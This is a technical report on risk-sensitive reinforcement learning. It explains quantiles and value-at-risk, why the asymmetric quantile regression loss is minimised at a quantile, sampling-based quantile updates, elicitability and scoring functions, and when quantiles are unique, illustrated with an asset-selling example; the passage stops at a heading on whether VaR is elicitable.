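# Learning quantile risk measures in sequential decisions with the quantile regression loss

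## Quantiles, value-at-risk and sequential decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience how to make a sequence of decisions. Each decision brings a numerical reward, and in the standard problem the agent aims to maximise the expected total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the expectation with another summary of the total, such as a quantile. The 5% quantile is roughly the level that the total falls below one time in twenty. Since the late 1970s, statisticians have estimated quantiles by minimising the quantile regression loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates at different rates. An agent can use the same loss to estimate quantiles of its future reward from the transitions it experiences, without a formula for the distribution or a model of the environment.

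### A higher mean or a higher 5% quantile

Alipour-Vaezi and Khodadadian (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives*, test learning algorithms on an old problem about selling an asset. A seller sees one offer per period, a whole number from 0 to 24, and either accepts it or refuses it and waits for the next. Every number is equally likely each time, whatever came before. The seller has ten decisions and gets nothing after refusing all ten offers. (Their version divides the sale price by 24, which changes nothing below.)

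Suppose a seller has two decisions left and the current offer is 11. Refusing brings one last offer, which the seller may as well take. That offer is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 24, so its mean is 12, and a seller who cares only about the mean refuses. But its 5% quantile is 1, while accepting now guarantees 11. A seller who owes 10 tomorrow has a good reason to accept, since refusing raises the mean by only 1 and leaves a 40% chance that the sale won't cover the debt.

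The quantile level sets the attitude to risk, with low levels giving conservative behaviour and high levels giving aggressive behaviour (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*). In the example, the 90% quantile of the gamble is 22, so a seller who maximises the 90% quantile refuses the 11 and would also refuse 20.

### Quantiles and value-at-risk

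The cumulative distribution function of a random outcome $X$ is $F(y) = P(X \le y)$, the probability that the outcome is at most $y$. For the seller's gamble it jumps by 0.04 at each whole number from 0 to 24 and is flat in between. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, an $\alpha$-quantile of $X$ is any value $y$ with

$$P(X < y) \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; P(X \le y).$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ only $y = 1$ qualifies, because the gamble pays less than 1 with probability 0.04 and at most 1 with probability 0.08. At $\alpha = 0.08$ every number from 1 to 2 qualifies, because $F$ stays at exactly 0.08 over that stretch. The smallest qualifying value is the lower quantile and the largest is the upper quantile:

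$$q^-_\alpha(X) = \inf\{y : F(y) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad q^+_\alpha(X) = \inf\{y : F(y) > \alpha\}.$$

The two formulas differ only in whether an inequality is strict, and they give the same number unless $F$ has a flat stretch at height $\alpha$.

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the name that finance gives to a quantile in its role as a measure of risk. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it for rewards as the upper quantile, and write it in a second way that is easier to read:

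$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = q^+_\alpha(X) = \sup\{z : P(X < z) \le \alpha\}.$$

In words, it is the highest target $z$ that the outcome falls below with probability at most $\alpha$. The rest of this report uses this definition. $X$ is always a reward, so higher values are better, and a small $\alpha$ corresponds to bad outcomes. Usage varies even among people who work with rewards. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues, for example, maximise the lower quantile.

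Papers on finance and operations research often work with losses or costs, which reverses the signs. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rules on bank capital, describes value at risk as "a measure of the worst expected loss" over a given horizon at a given confidence level. If the 5% quantile of a trading desk's daily profit is −20, the bank reports a VaR of 20 at 95% confidence. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, keep $\alpha$ small but define VaR as the lower $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of a cost. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, start from a reward and define VaR as the smallest amount of money to add to it that brings the probability of a negative result down to $\alpha$.

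These definitions agree up to sign. If the cost is $Z = -X$, then $P(Z \le z) \ge 1-\alpha$ holds exactly when $P(X < -z) \le \alpha$, so the smallest such $z$ is minus the largest target that $X$ misses with probability at most $\alpha$. The lower quantile of the cost is therefore minus the upper quantile of the reward. This conversion is worth checking whenever a formula is taken from one literature to the other, because a mistake can make a cautious objective risk-seeking.

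People disagree about whether a quantile is a good measure of risk. If the buyer in the earlier example of a sure sale at 11 has a 0.04 probability of being a fraud who causes the seller to lose 1,000, the mean drops from 11 to about −29. The 5% quantile stays at 11 because the probability of the loss is below 5%. Shapiro and Li treat this insensitivity as a virtue. They show that adding an arbitrarily small probability of an extreme cost to a distribution can change both the mean and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, by any amount. VaR changes little as long as the added probability is below $\alpha$. They also report the opposite view, that CVaR is the better measure because it takes large losses into account. Which view is right seems to depend on where the extreme outcome comes from. Ignoring it is sensible if it is an error in the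 data, but a seller who looks only at the 5% quantile will miss a real risk of fraud.

### Markov decision processes

The seller's problem is a small Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s,a,s')$ and gives the reward $r(s,a,s')$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the seller, a state is the current offer and the number of decisions left, and the actions are to accept or to refuse.

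Two more numbers complete the model. The horizon $T$ is the number of decisions, which may be infinite, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$, the return is

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \cdots$$

up to the horizon. (With a finite horizon $\gamma$ can equal 1, as it does for the seller.) A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and in the most general case it may use the whole history so far and may randomise. Once the policy is fixed, $G$ is a random variable with a distribution of its own, and the choice between objectives is a choice of what to read off that distribution. The standard agent looks for the policy with the largest $\mathbb{E}[G]$. The risk-sensitive agent looks for the policy with the largest $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G)$.

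For the mean there is an efficient way to search. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a,S') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S',a') \,\big],$$

where $S'$ is the random next state. The equation reduces a problem about whole sequences to a chain of problems about single steps. With one decision left, the seller accepts anything. With two left, refusing is worth 12, the mean of a fresh offer, so the seller accepts 12 or more. With three left, refusing is worth the mean of the larger of 12 and a fresh offer, which comes to 15.12, and the seller holds out for at least 16. Seven more steps of this kind solve the problem.

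When the goal is to maximize the mean total reward over a finite horizon, the best action at each stage depends only on the current state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give general conditions under which some policy that depends only on the current state is also optimal for the mean over an infinite horizon with discounting. Such a policy may not be optimal for VaR, because an agent that wants its total reward to reach a target may need to remember how much it has already collected.

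### Q-learning as descent on a squared loss

The calculation for the seller used the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins outlined in 1989, does without them. The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action. After each transition, in which it took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and landed in $s'$, it forms the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

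and moves the old estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose the table's value for refusing with two decisions left is 10. The seller refuses and the last offer is 20, so the target is 20 and, with $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate rises to 11. The next time, the last offer is 3 and the estimate falls to 10.2. The agent doesn't need to know that the offers are uniform. After many rounds its estimate hovers around 12, and it converges to 12 if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

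This rule is stochastic gradient descent on the squared loss $\tfrac12 (y - q)^2$, where $q$ is the estimate. The derivative of the loss with respect to $q$ is $-(y - q)$, so a downhill step of size $\eta$ adds $\eta(y - q)$ to the estimate, which is the Q-learning update. The step is stochastic because it uses one random transition instead of an average over all of them.

The agent forms its target by combining one observed reward with an estimate of the remaining return from its own table. In reinforcement learning, this is called bootstrapping. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) explains the tradeoff for the simpler task of evaluating a fixed policy. A bootstrapped target is generally biased, since the table may be wrong about the next state, but it often varies less than the full return, and the agent can compute it from a single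 transition.

Bootstrapping also means that the update is not true gradient descent. The target depends on the same estimates that the agent is adjusting, and the update ignores that dependence. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that when a parametrised function replaces the table, the usual loss takes the target "as a given quantity", so the resulting step is a semi-gradient. The true Bellman error averages over the possible next states before squaring, and one sampled transition is not enough to determine that average. Semi-gradient methods do well in practice, although *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that they converge less robustly than true gradient methods. For tables, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 as long as the agent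 keeps trying every action in every state.

### What has to change for a quantile

Why does a squared loss lead to the mean? For any random variable $X$ with finite variance and any estimate $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-u)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \big(\mathbb{E}[X] - u\big)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on $u$, so the expected loss is smallest only at $u = \mathbb{E}[X]$. An agent that performs gradient descent on the squared loss, one sample at a time, therefore moves toward the mean, even if the distribution is unknown. To learn a quantile this way, the agent needs a loss whose expected value is smallest at the quantile. An absolute error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently has this property.

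Changing the loss is not enough, because the Bellman equation also depends on a property of the mean. The average return equals the average, over next states, of the average return given each next state. This is called the tower property, and it lets the agent substitute an estimate at $s'$ for the rest of the return. Hau and colleagues (2023) point out that most risk measures lack this property when applied to the whole return. For VaR, Xia and Pan (2025) note in *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* that it is not additive, so traditional dynamic programming, the step-by-step method that solved the seller's problem, does not apply to it directly.

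One response is to change the objective until a Bellman equation holds again. A static risk measure is one that the agent applies once, to the distribution of the whole return. A nested risk measure is one that it applies again at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) writes the nested form, for a risk measure $\rho$, as

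$$\rho\big(R_0 + \gamma\,\rho\big(R_1 + \gamma\,\rho(R_2 + \cdots)\big)\big).$$

The static and nested versions of the mean coincide, but those of a quantile generally do not. Rojas and Lee (2025) note in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that nested measures can restore a Bellman-type recursion but have values that are hard to interpret, whereas the value of a static measure has a plain meaning. For example, a seller can explain what it means for the final sale price to miss a target at most 5% of the time, but would find it much harder to explain what a 5% quantile of a 5% quantile, nested ten layers deep, means in practice.

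The other response is to keep the static objective and look for a different recursion. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2025) did this in *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs*, and their recursion supports a form of Q-learning that needs no transition probabilities.

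## Why a quantile minimises an asymmetric loss

For an outcome $x$ and an estimate $y$, let $\delta = x - y$ be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the estimate. The quantile loss at level $\alpha$ is

$$\ell_\alpha(\delta) = \max\big(\alpha\delta,\; -(1-\alpha)\delta\big).$$

The loss is $\alpha$ per unit of underestimation and $1-\alpha$ per unit of overestimation. At $\alpha = 0.05$, an estimate that is 1 too high has a loss of 0.95, nineteen times the loss of 0.05 for an estimate that is 1 too low. This asymmetry favours low estimates, and the expected loss is smallest at the 5% quantile. At $\alpha = 1/2$, both errors are weighted equally and the loss is half the absolute error.

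### The slope of the expected loss

Let $L(y) = \mathbb{E}[\ell_\alpha(X-y)]$ be the expected loss of the estimate $y$, and suppose for now that $X$ has a finite mean, so that $L(y)$ is finite. For each outcome of $X$, the loss as a function of $y$ is the larger of two straight lines, so it is convex. $L$ is an average of these convex functions, so it is convex too. It therefore has a left slope and a right slope at every point, and a point is a global minimum if its left slope is at most zero and its right slope is at least zero.

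To find the slope on the right, raise the estimate from $y$ by a small amount $h$. For every outcome at or below $y$ the overestimate grows by $h$, which costs $(1-\alpha)h$. For the outcomes above $y$ the underestimate shrinks by $h$, which saves $\alpha h$. (The estimate overtakes any outcomes between $y$ and $y+h$, but their probability goes to zero with $h$.) Hence

$$L'_+(y) = (1-\alpha)P(X \le y) - \alpha P(X > y) = P(X \le y) - \alpha.$$

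On the left the only change is that outcomes exactly equal to $y$ count with those above it:

$$L'_-(y) = (1-\alpha)P(X < y) - \alpha P(X \ge y) = P(X < y) - \alpha.$$

So $y$ minimises $L$ exactly when

$$P(X < y) \;\le\; \alpha \;\le\; P(X \le y),$$

which is the definition of an $\alpha$-quantile. Every quantile is a minimiser and every minimiser is a quantile. Hau and colleagues state the result as a lemma for outcomes with finitely many values, and build their Q-learning algorithm on it.

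If no single outcome has positive probability, the two slopes agree and the expected loss is minimised when $(1-\alpha)P(X<y) = \alpha P(X>y)$. At the 5% quantile, raising the estimate slightly has a 5% chance of increasing the loss by 0.95 per unit and a 95% chance of reducing it by 0.05 per unit, so the expected changes cancel. This condition depends only on the probability of outcomes on each side of the estimate, not on their distances from it. With the squared loss, each outcome contributes to the slope in proportion to its distance from the estimate, so the minimum is at the mean.

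Adding up the slopes also gives the price of a wrong estimate. If $q$ is an $\alpha$-quantile, then

$$L(y) - L(q) = \int_q^y \big(F(u) - \alpha\big)\,du.$$

An estimate can be far from $q$ and still have almost the same expected loss as $q$ if very little probability lies between them. The quantile loss is therefore a poor guide to the exact location of a quantile in a sparse part of the distribution.

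### A three-point example

Let $X$ be 0, 4 or 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and let $\alpha = 0.25$, so that the loss is 0.75 per unit of overestimation and 0.25 per unit of underestimation.

| Estimate | Cost of overestimates | Cost of underestimates | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 × (0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 10) = 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.60 | 0.25 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.75 | 1.35 |
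| 10 | 0.75 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 6) = 2.85 | 0 | 2.85 |

Between these points $L$ is a straight line, because $F$ is flat there. Its slope is $0.2 - 0.25 = -0.05$ from 0 to 4 and $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ from 4 to 10, so the minimum is at the kink, at 4. Indeed $P(X<4) = 0.2$ and $P(X \le 4) = 0.5$, with 0.25 between them. (At $\alpha = 0.2$ the first of these slopes would be zero, and every estimate from 0 to 4 would do equally well.)

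Minimising the squared loss would give the mean, 6.2, and the outcome falls below 6.2 half the time. Raising the largest outcome from 10 to 1,000 would increase the mean to 501.2 but leave the quantile at 4.

### Outcomes without a finite mean

If $X$ has no finite mean, as with the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, $L(y)$ is infinite for every $y$ and there is nothing to minimise. The quantiles still exist, so the trouble lies in the bookkeeping. Subtracting the loss of the estimate 0 removes it:

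$$\tilde L(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_\alpha(X-y) - \ell_\alpha(X)\big].$$

Moving the estimate from 0 to $y$ changes the loss by at most $|y|$ whatever the outcome, so $\tilde L(y)$ is always finite. The subtracted term does not depend on $y$, so it does not change the slopes, and the minimisers of $\tilde L$ are still exactly the $\alpha$-quantiles.

### Learning the quantile from samples

The derivation used $F$, but an agent that sees only samples can still follow the slope. For a single sample $x$, the loss has slope $1-\alpha$ in $y$ if $x < y$ and $-\alpha$ if $x > y$. A downhill step of size $\beta$ is therefore

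$$y \leftarrow y + \beta\big(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{x < y\}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x<y\}$ is 1 if the sample is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. The estimate rises by $\beta\alpha$ or falls by $\beta(1-\alpha)$. On average it moves by $\beta(\alpha - P(X<y))$, which is minus $\beta$ times the left slope of $L$.

In the three-point example with $\beta = 0.1$, each sample moves the estimate up 0.025 or down 0.075. When the estimate is between 0 and 4, it goes up four times in five, so it rises by an average of 0.005 per sample. Between 4 and 10, it goes up and down equally often, so it falls by an average of 0.025 per sample. An estimate that starts at 0 needs about 800 samples to reach 4, and one that starts at 10 needs about 240.

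The usual way to estimate a quantile is to store the sample, sort it and take the value at the right rank. In *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that this takes too much memory when data keep arriving. The sampling rule stores one number and makes one comparison per sample. It doesn't need the density, because the slope can be estimated from the fraction of samples below the current estimate.

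The sampling rule is older than quantile regression. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) studied how to find the level at which an unknown increasing function equals $\alpha$, using only noisy experiments at levels the experimenter chooses. When the function is $F$, their procedure is the sampling rule, except for how it treats ties. They arrived at it by looking for a root of $F(y) = \alpha$, without using a loss.

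The estimate converges to a single value only if the steps shrink. The textbook conditions are that the steps add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move any distance, and that their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise fades. The condition on the squares is unnecessary for quantiles. *Non asymptotic controls on a recursive superquantile approximation* (2020) proves convergence with probability 1 for steps proportional to $n^{-a}$ with any $a$ between 0 and 1. If the step $\beta$ stays constant, the estimate keeps moving. Wei and colleagues show, for independent samples and rational quantile levels such as 0.05, that the estimate then has a unique long-run distribution. As $\beta$ shrinks, this distribution becomes Gaussian around the quantile, with a spread proportional to $\sqrt\beta$. The proof required some new techniques because the quantile loss has a corner and is not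 strongly convex, meaning that it does not curve upward everywhere at least as fast as some parabola.

### What bounded steps cost

No sample can move the estimate by more than $\beta$. With a squared loss and a step size of 0.1, an outlier reward of 1,000 would raise an estimate near zero by about 100. Under the quantile rule, it has the same effect as any other reward above the estimate. However, $\beta$ is measured in units of reward, so a value that suits rewards between 0 and 1 is far too small for rewards in the thousands.

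Extreme levels are harder still, because the steps in one direction are tiny. *The Proximal Robbins-Monro Method* (2015) gives the example of estimating the 99.9% quantile of a standard normal distribution, which is about 3.09. The estimate starts at −10, and the initial step size is 297, the reciprocal of the density at the quantile, as standard theory recommends. The first sample is almost certainly above −10, so the estimate jumps to about 287. The $i$-th step can then lower it by at most 0.297/$i$, and the sum of these steps grows only logarithmically, so returning to the quantile takes at least $e^{956}$ samples. In simulations of 100,000 steps, the plain rule worked only when the initial step size was between roughly 11 and 15.

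A cautious agent faces the opposite danger. At $\alpha = 0.001$, an estimate that has fallen too low rises by only $0.001\beta$ per update. The 2015 paper addresses this by replacing each large step with 50 small ones, each partly pulled back towards the previous estimate. With the same number of samples, this version stayed close to 3.09 across the whole range of step sizes, apart from a slight bias at the extremes.

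An agent's samples also tend to depend on one another, since each transition starts where the last one ended. Li, Lei and Wu (2026) show in *Directional Bias in Quantile SGD and Score-Inversion Inference under Dependence* that this can bias the estimate. Recent samples have moved the estimate, and if they also help to predict whether the next sample will land near it, those movements no longer cancel on average. In one of their examples, at the 25% quantile, the bias is −0.113 times the step size. Running the same series backwards changes this to −0.038 times the step size, although the distribution and the quantile are the same. The bias disappears as the step size shrinks, and after 48,000 observations it is 4.5% of the standard deviation of the averaged estimate. This is harmless for a single stream, but averaging about 500 independent streams would reduce the noise to about the size of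 the bias.

### From a number to a function

An agent needs a different quantile for every state, and with many states it needs a function that produces them. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended the minimisation from a single number to a linear model, where the estimate is a weighted sum $w \cdot z$ of observed features $z$. Minimising the average quantile loss over the weights $w$ fits a conditional quantile, just as least squares fits a conditional mean. According to Gneiting, the minimising property of the quantile had already appeared in a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1967 textbook by Ferguson.

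The sampling rule carries over by the chain rule:

$$w \leftarrow w + \beta\big(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{x < w \cdot z\}\big)\,z.$$

The update still uses the outcome $x$ only in a comparison, but the length of the step now depends on the features. *Finite-Sample Distribution Theory and Efficient Large-Scale Inference for Online Quantile Regression* (2026) analyses this kind of rule with a constant step size, and its error bound therefore requires moment conditions on the features.

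### Scoring functions and elicitability

The general theory of such losses grew out of the question of how a planner should pay a forecaster so that an honest forecast earns the most. Kent Osband took this up in an unpublished 1985 thesis on cost forecasting. In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989), the planner asks an agent of unknown expertise to forecast a mean, and cannot check how precise the forecast is or what it cost to make. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008 for quantities that a forecaster does best to report honestly under some penalty. A quantile is elicitable because a forecaster who pays the quantile loss as a penalty does best to report the quantile.

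Gneiting (2010) brought these ideas together for statisticians in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. His definitions use an interval $I$ of possible outcomes, a class $\mathcal{F}$ of distributions on $I$, and a rule $T$ that assigns to each distribution $F$ a set $T(F)$ of correct values. For the mean, $T(F)$ has one member, but for a quantile it may have many.

- A scoring function $S(y,x) \ge 0$ gives the penalty for the estimate $y$ when the outcome is $x$.
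- $S$ is consistent for $T$ if $\mathbb{E}_F[S(t,X)] \le \mathbb{E}_F[S(y,X)]$ for every $F$ in $\mathcal{F}$, every $t$ in $T(F)$ and every $y$ in $I$.
- $S$ is strictly consistent if, in addition, equality holds only when $y$ is itself in $T(F)$.
- $T$ is elicitable relative to $\mathcal{F}$ if some scoring function is strictly consistent for it.

Consistency alone is not enough for learning. A score that is always zero is consistent for every quantity, because correct values do no worse than wrong ones. Strict consistency allows a learner to find the quantity by minimising the expected score, because only correct values reach the minimum.

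Whether a loss is strictly consistent also depends on the class $\mathcal{F}$ of distributions. The squared error is strictly consistent for the mean among distributions with finite variance. Among all distributions with a finite mean, it is only consistent, because every estimate has infinite expected loss when the variance is infinite. Similarly, the quantile loss is strictly consistent for the quantile among distributions with a finite mean.

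Letting $T(F)$ be a set keeps the score strictly consistent when a quantile is not unique. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives a distribution with a gap, for which every estimate from 0 to 1/2 has the same expected score. If only the lowest of these counted as correct, the score would be consistent but not strictly consistent.

Frongillo and Waggoner observe in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that scoring rules and loss functions are the same up to a sign, so the same theory applies to machine learning. Whether a sufficiently flexible regression model learns the intended quantity depends on whether its loss elicits that quantity from the distribution of outcomes at each input.

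### What a mismatched loss does

Gneiting uses a simulated asset to show the danger of choosing a loss carelessly. The asset's value each day is the square of a normal variable with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes from day to day. Its long-run average value is 1. A statistician knows the process and forecasts the conditional mean, $\sigma_t^2$. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. Gneiting scored their forecasts over 100,000 days with four common measures. Two of these are the percentage error, which divides the absolute error by the outcome, and the relative error, which divides it by the forecast.

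| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| "Mr. Bayes" | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician beats the optimist and the pessimist only on squared error. The pessimist, who ignores the data, has the lowest absolute and percentage errors of the three, and the optimist has the lowest relative error. The last row shows a forecaster who knows what the statistician knows and also learns the scoring function in advance. He forecasts $\sigma_t^2$ under squared error, the median $0.455\sigma_t^2$ under absolute error, and $2.366\sigma_t^2$ under relative error. Under percentage error, he forecasts a number as close to zero as possible.

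Like Mr. Bayes, a learning algorithm adjusts its estimate to whatever loss it minimises. Someone who replaces the squared loss with the absolute loss to reduce the influence of outliers will get an estimate for this asset that is less than half the mean, and more data will not correct it.

### All the consistent scores for a quantile

The quantile loss is one of many that lead to the same answer. Gneiting, drawing on results by Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), gives the whole family:

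$$S(y,x) = \big(\mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\} - \alpha\big)\big(g(y) - g(x)\big),$$

where $y$ is the estimate, $x$ the outcome and $g$ any nondecreasing function. (Gneiting uses the two letters the other way round.) The name for these scores is generalised piecewise linear, and $g(y) = y$ gives back the quantile loss. Each of them is the quantile loss after a change of scale. This works because quantiles move with the scale: under an increasing $g$, the median of $g(X)$ is $g$ of the median of $X$, which is not true of the mean.

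For the three-point example, $g(y) = \sqrt{y}$ gives expected scores of about 0.55 at 0, 0.45 at 4 and 0.74 at 10. These scores differ from those of the quantile loss, but the minimum is still at 4.

The converse is that no other scores will do, as long as the score is zero when the estimate is exactly right, continuous in the estimate, and smooth in it away from the outcome. A short argument shows why. Let $X$ be $a$ with probability $\alpha$ and a larger number $b$ otherwise. Every $y$ between $a$ and $b$ is then an $\alpha$-quantile, so a consistent score must have the same expected value at all of them. Its expected slope there is zero:

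$$\alpha\, S'(y,a) + (1-\alpha)\, S'(y,b) = 0,$$

where $S'$ is the derivative in the estimate. So $S'(y,a)/(1-\alpha)$ equals $-S'(y,b)/\alpha$. The left side does not involve $b$ and the right side does not involve $a$, so both equal some function $h(y)$ of the estimate alone. That makes the slope $h(y)\big(\mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\} - \alpha\big)$ for every outcome $x \ne y$. Integrating from $x$ to $y$ gives the family, with $h$ as the derivative of $g$. The function $h$ cannot be negative, because the score cannot.

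Strict consistency holds if $g$ is strictly increasing and $\mathbb{E}[g(X)]$ is finite. Where $g$ is flat, moving the estimate does not change the loss, so an estimate that is not a quantile may have the same expected loss as one that is. Choosing a bounded, strictly increasing $g$, such as $1/(1+e^{-y})$, is another way to avoid requiring a finite mean. It makes $\mathbb{E}[g(X)]$ finite for every distribution, so quantiles are elicitable with no restriction on the tails.

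For a learner, changing $g$ has a simple effect. The sampling rule becomes

$$y \leftarrow y + \beta\, g'(y)\big(\alpha - \mathbf{1}\{x < y\}\big),$$

which is the original rule with a step size that depends on the current estimate. A logarithmic $g$, for positive outcomes, makes the score depend only on the ratio of estimate to outcome, which may suit rewards that range over several orders of magnitude. But only a straight-line $g$ keeps the loss convex in the estimate for every outcome, and that is a good practical reason to stay with the ordinary quantile loss.

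## When the quantile is unique

For every level $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the expected quantile loss has at least one minimiser, but it can have infinitely many. For the seller's last offer, every number from 1 to 2 is an 8% quantile, and an agent that minimises the loss may learn any of them.

For $0 < \alpha < 1$, the $\alpha$-quantile is unique if and only if $F$ does not equal $\alpha$ on any interval of positive length.

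To prove it, suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both $\alpha$-quantiles, with $a < b$. Then $F(a) \ge \alpha$ because $a$ is a quantile, and $P(X < b) \le \alpha$ because $b$ is one. For any $y$ from $a$ up to, but not including, $b$,

$$\alpha \;\le\; F(a) \;\le\; F(y) \;\le\; P(X < b) \;\le\; \alpha,$$

so $F(y) = \alpha$ on the whole stretch. Conversely, suppose that $F$ equals $\alpha$ on an interval, and take any $y$ in it. Then $P(X \le y) = \alpha$ and $P(X < y) \le \alpha$, so $y$ is an $\alpha$-quantile.

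Two things therefore have to coincide. The distribution must have a gap, and exactly $\alpha$ of the probability must lie below that gap. A gap at any other height does no harm. (At $\alpha = 0$ the condition would be useless, because every number below the smallest possible outcome qualifies as a quantile.)

### Crossing, jumping and staying flat

Rowland and colleagues illustrate three ways in which $F$ can meet the level $\alpha$. The slope of the expected loss is $F - \alpha$, so each case gives the expected loss a different shape.

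If $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing where it crosses $\alpha$, the crossing point is the only $\alpha$-quantile. For a uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, the 0.3-quantile is 0.3. The slope of the expected loss changes smoothly from negative to positive at the quantile, so the expected loss has a rounded bottom.

If $F$ jumps from below $\alpha$ to above it, the location of the jump is the only quantile. In the earlier three-point example (0, 4 and 10 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5), 4 is the only quantile at every level strictly between 0.2 and 0.5, including 0.25. The loss has a sharp corner at 4.

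If $F$ equals $\alpha$ on an interval, the expected loss has zero slope there, and every point in the interval minimizes it. This happens with the same three-point distribution at $\alpha = 0.5$. For an estimate $y$ between 4 and 10, overestimates contribute $0.5\,(0.2y + 0.3(y-4)) = 0.25y - 0.6$ to the expected loss and underestimates contribute $0.25\,(10-y) = 2.5 - 0.25y$. The sum is 1.9 for every such $y$. The endpoint 10 is also a median, even though $F(10) = 1$, because the outcome is less than 10 with probability exactly 0.5.

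### Uniqueness is not continuity

This condition is different from continuity. A distribution is continuous if no single outcome has positive probability, so that $F$ has no jumps. A quantile can fail to be unique because $F$ has a flat stretch, but not because it has a jump.

Continuity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a quantile to be unique. A distribution spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$ is continuous, but half of its probability lies below the gap, so every point of $[1,2]$ is a median. The 0.25-quantile of the three-point distribution is unique even though that distribution is discrete.

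The confusion may come from the quantile function, which gives the quantile for each level. It is the inverse of $F$, so flat stretches of $F$ become jumps in the quantile function, and jumps in $F$ become flat stretches. For the two-interval distribution, the quantile is $2\alpha$ below $\alpha = 0.5$ and $2\alpha + 1$ above it, so the quantile function jumps from 1 to 2 at $\alpha = 0.5$. The quantile at level $\alpha$ is unique exactly when the quantile function is continuous at $\alpha$, whether or not $F$ is continuous.

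The quantile is unique at every level if $F$ is strictly increasing wherever it is between 0 and 1. An agent that uses only one level doesn't need a condition this strong. For example, the two-interval distribution fails the condition, but only its median is ambiguous.

### VaR is the upper end of the set

The minimisers of the quantile loss form the set of quantiles, and VaR is the largest number in that set. When the set is an interval, a minimiser can therefore understate VaR but can't overstate it. The three-point distribution has a VaR of 10 at $\alpha = 0.5$, but 5 minimises the loss equally well, so a learner that minimises the loss could return 5.

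This can change a decision. Suppose the alternative is a certain reward of 7. An agent that maximises VaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ should prefer the lottery, but it takes the 7 if its estimate for the lottery is 5. More training won't help, because the expected loss is the same at 5 and at 10. With a step size of 0.1, the sampling rule moves any estimate between 4 and 10 up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, so the estimate follows a random walk. If the steps shrink fast enough, the estimate settles at a random value.

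Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, instead define VaR as the lower quantile of profit with the sign reversed, but their formula for estimating it from a sample does not always match this definition. For $n$ past results, the formula takes the one ranked $\lfloor n\alpha \rfloor + 1$ from the bottom. When $n\alpha$ is a whole number, this is the upper quantile of the sample, while the definition gives the result ranked $n\alpha$. In their example with 1,000 scenarios for a derivatives portfolio, the definition at $\alpha = 0.01$ gives the tenth-worst scenario and the formula gives the eleventh-worst. The difference is negligible unless the two results are far apart.

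Any quantile at a level above $\alpha$ is at least $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, and any quantile at level $\alpha$ or below is at most $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$. In the three-point example, the unique quantiles at levels 0.49 and 0.51 are 4 and 10. Hau and colleagues use bounds of this kind to control the error in their Q-learning algorithm.

### Is VaR elicitable?

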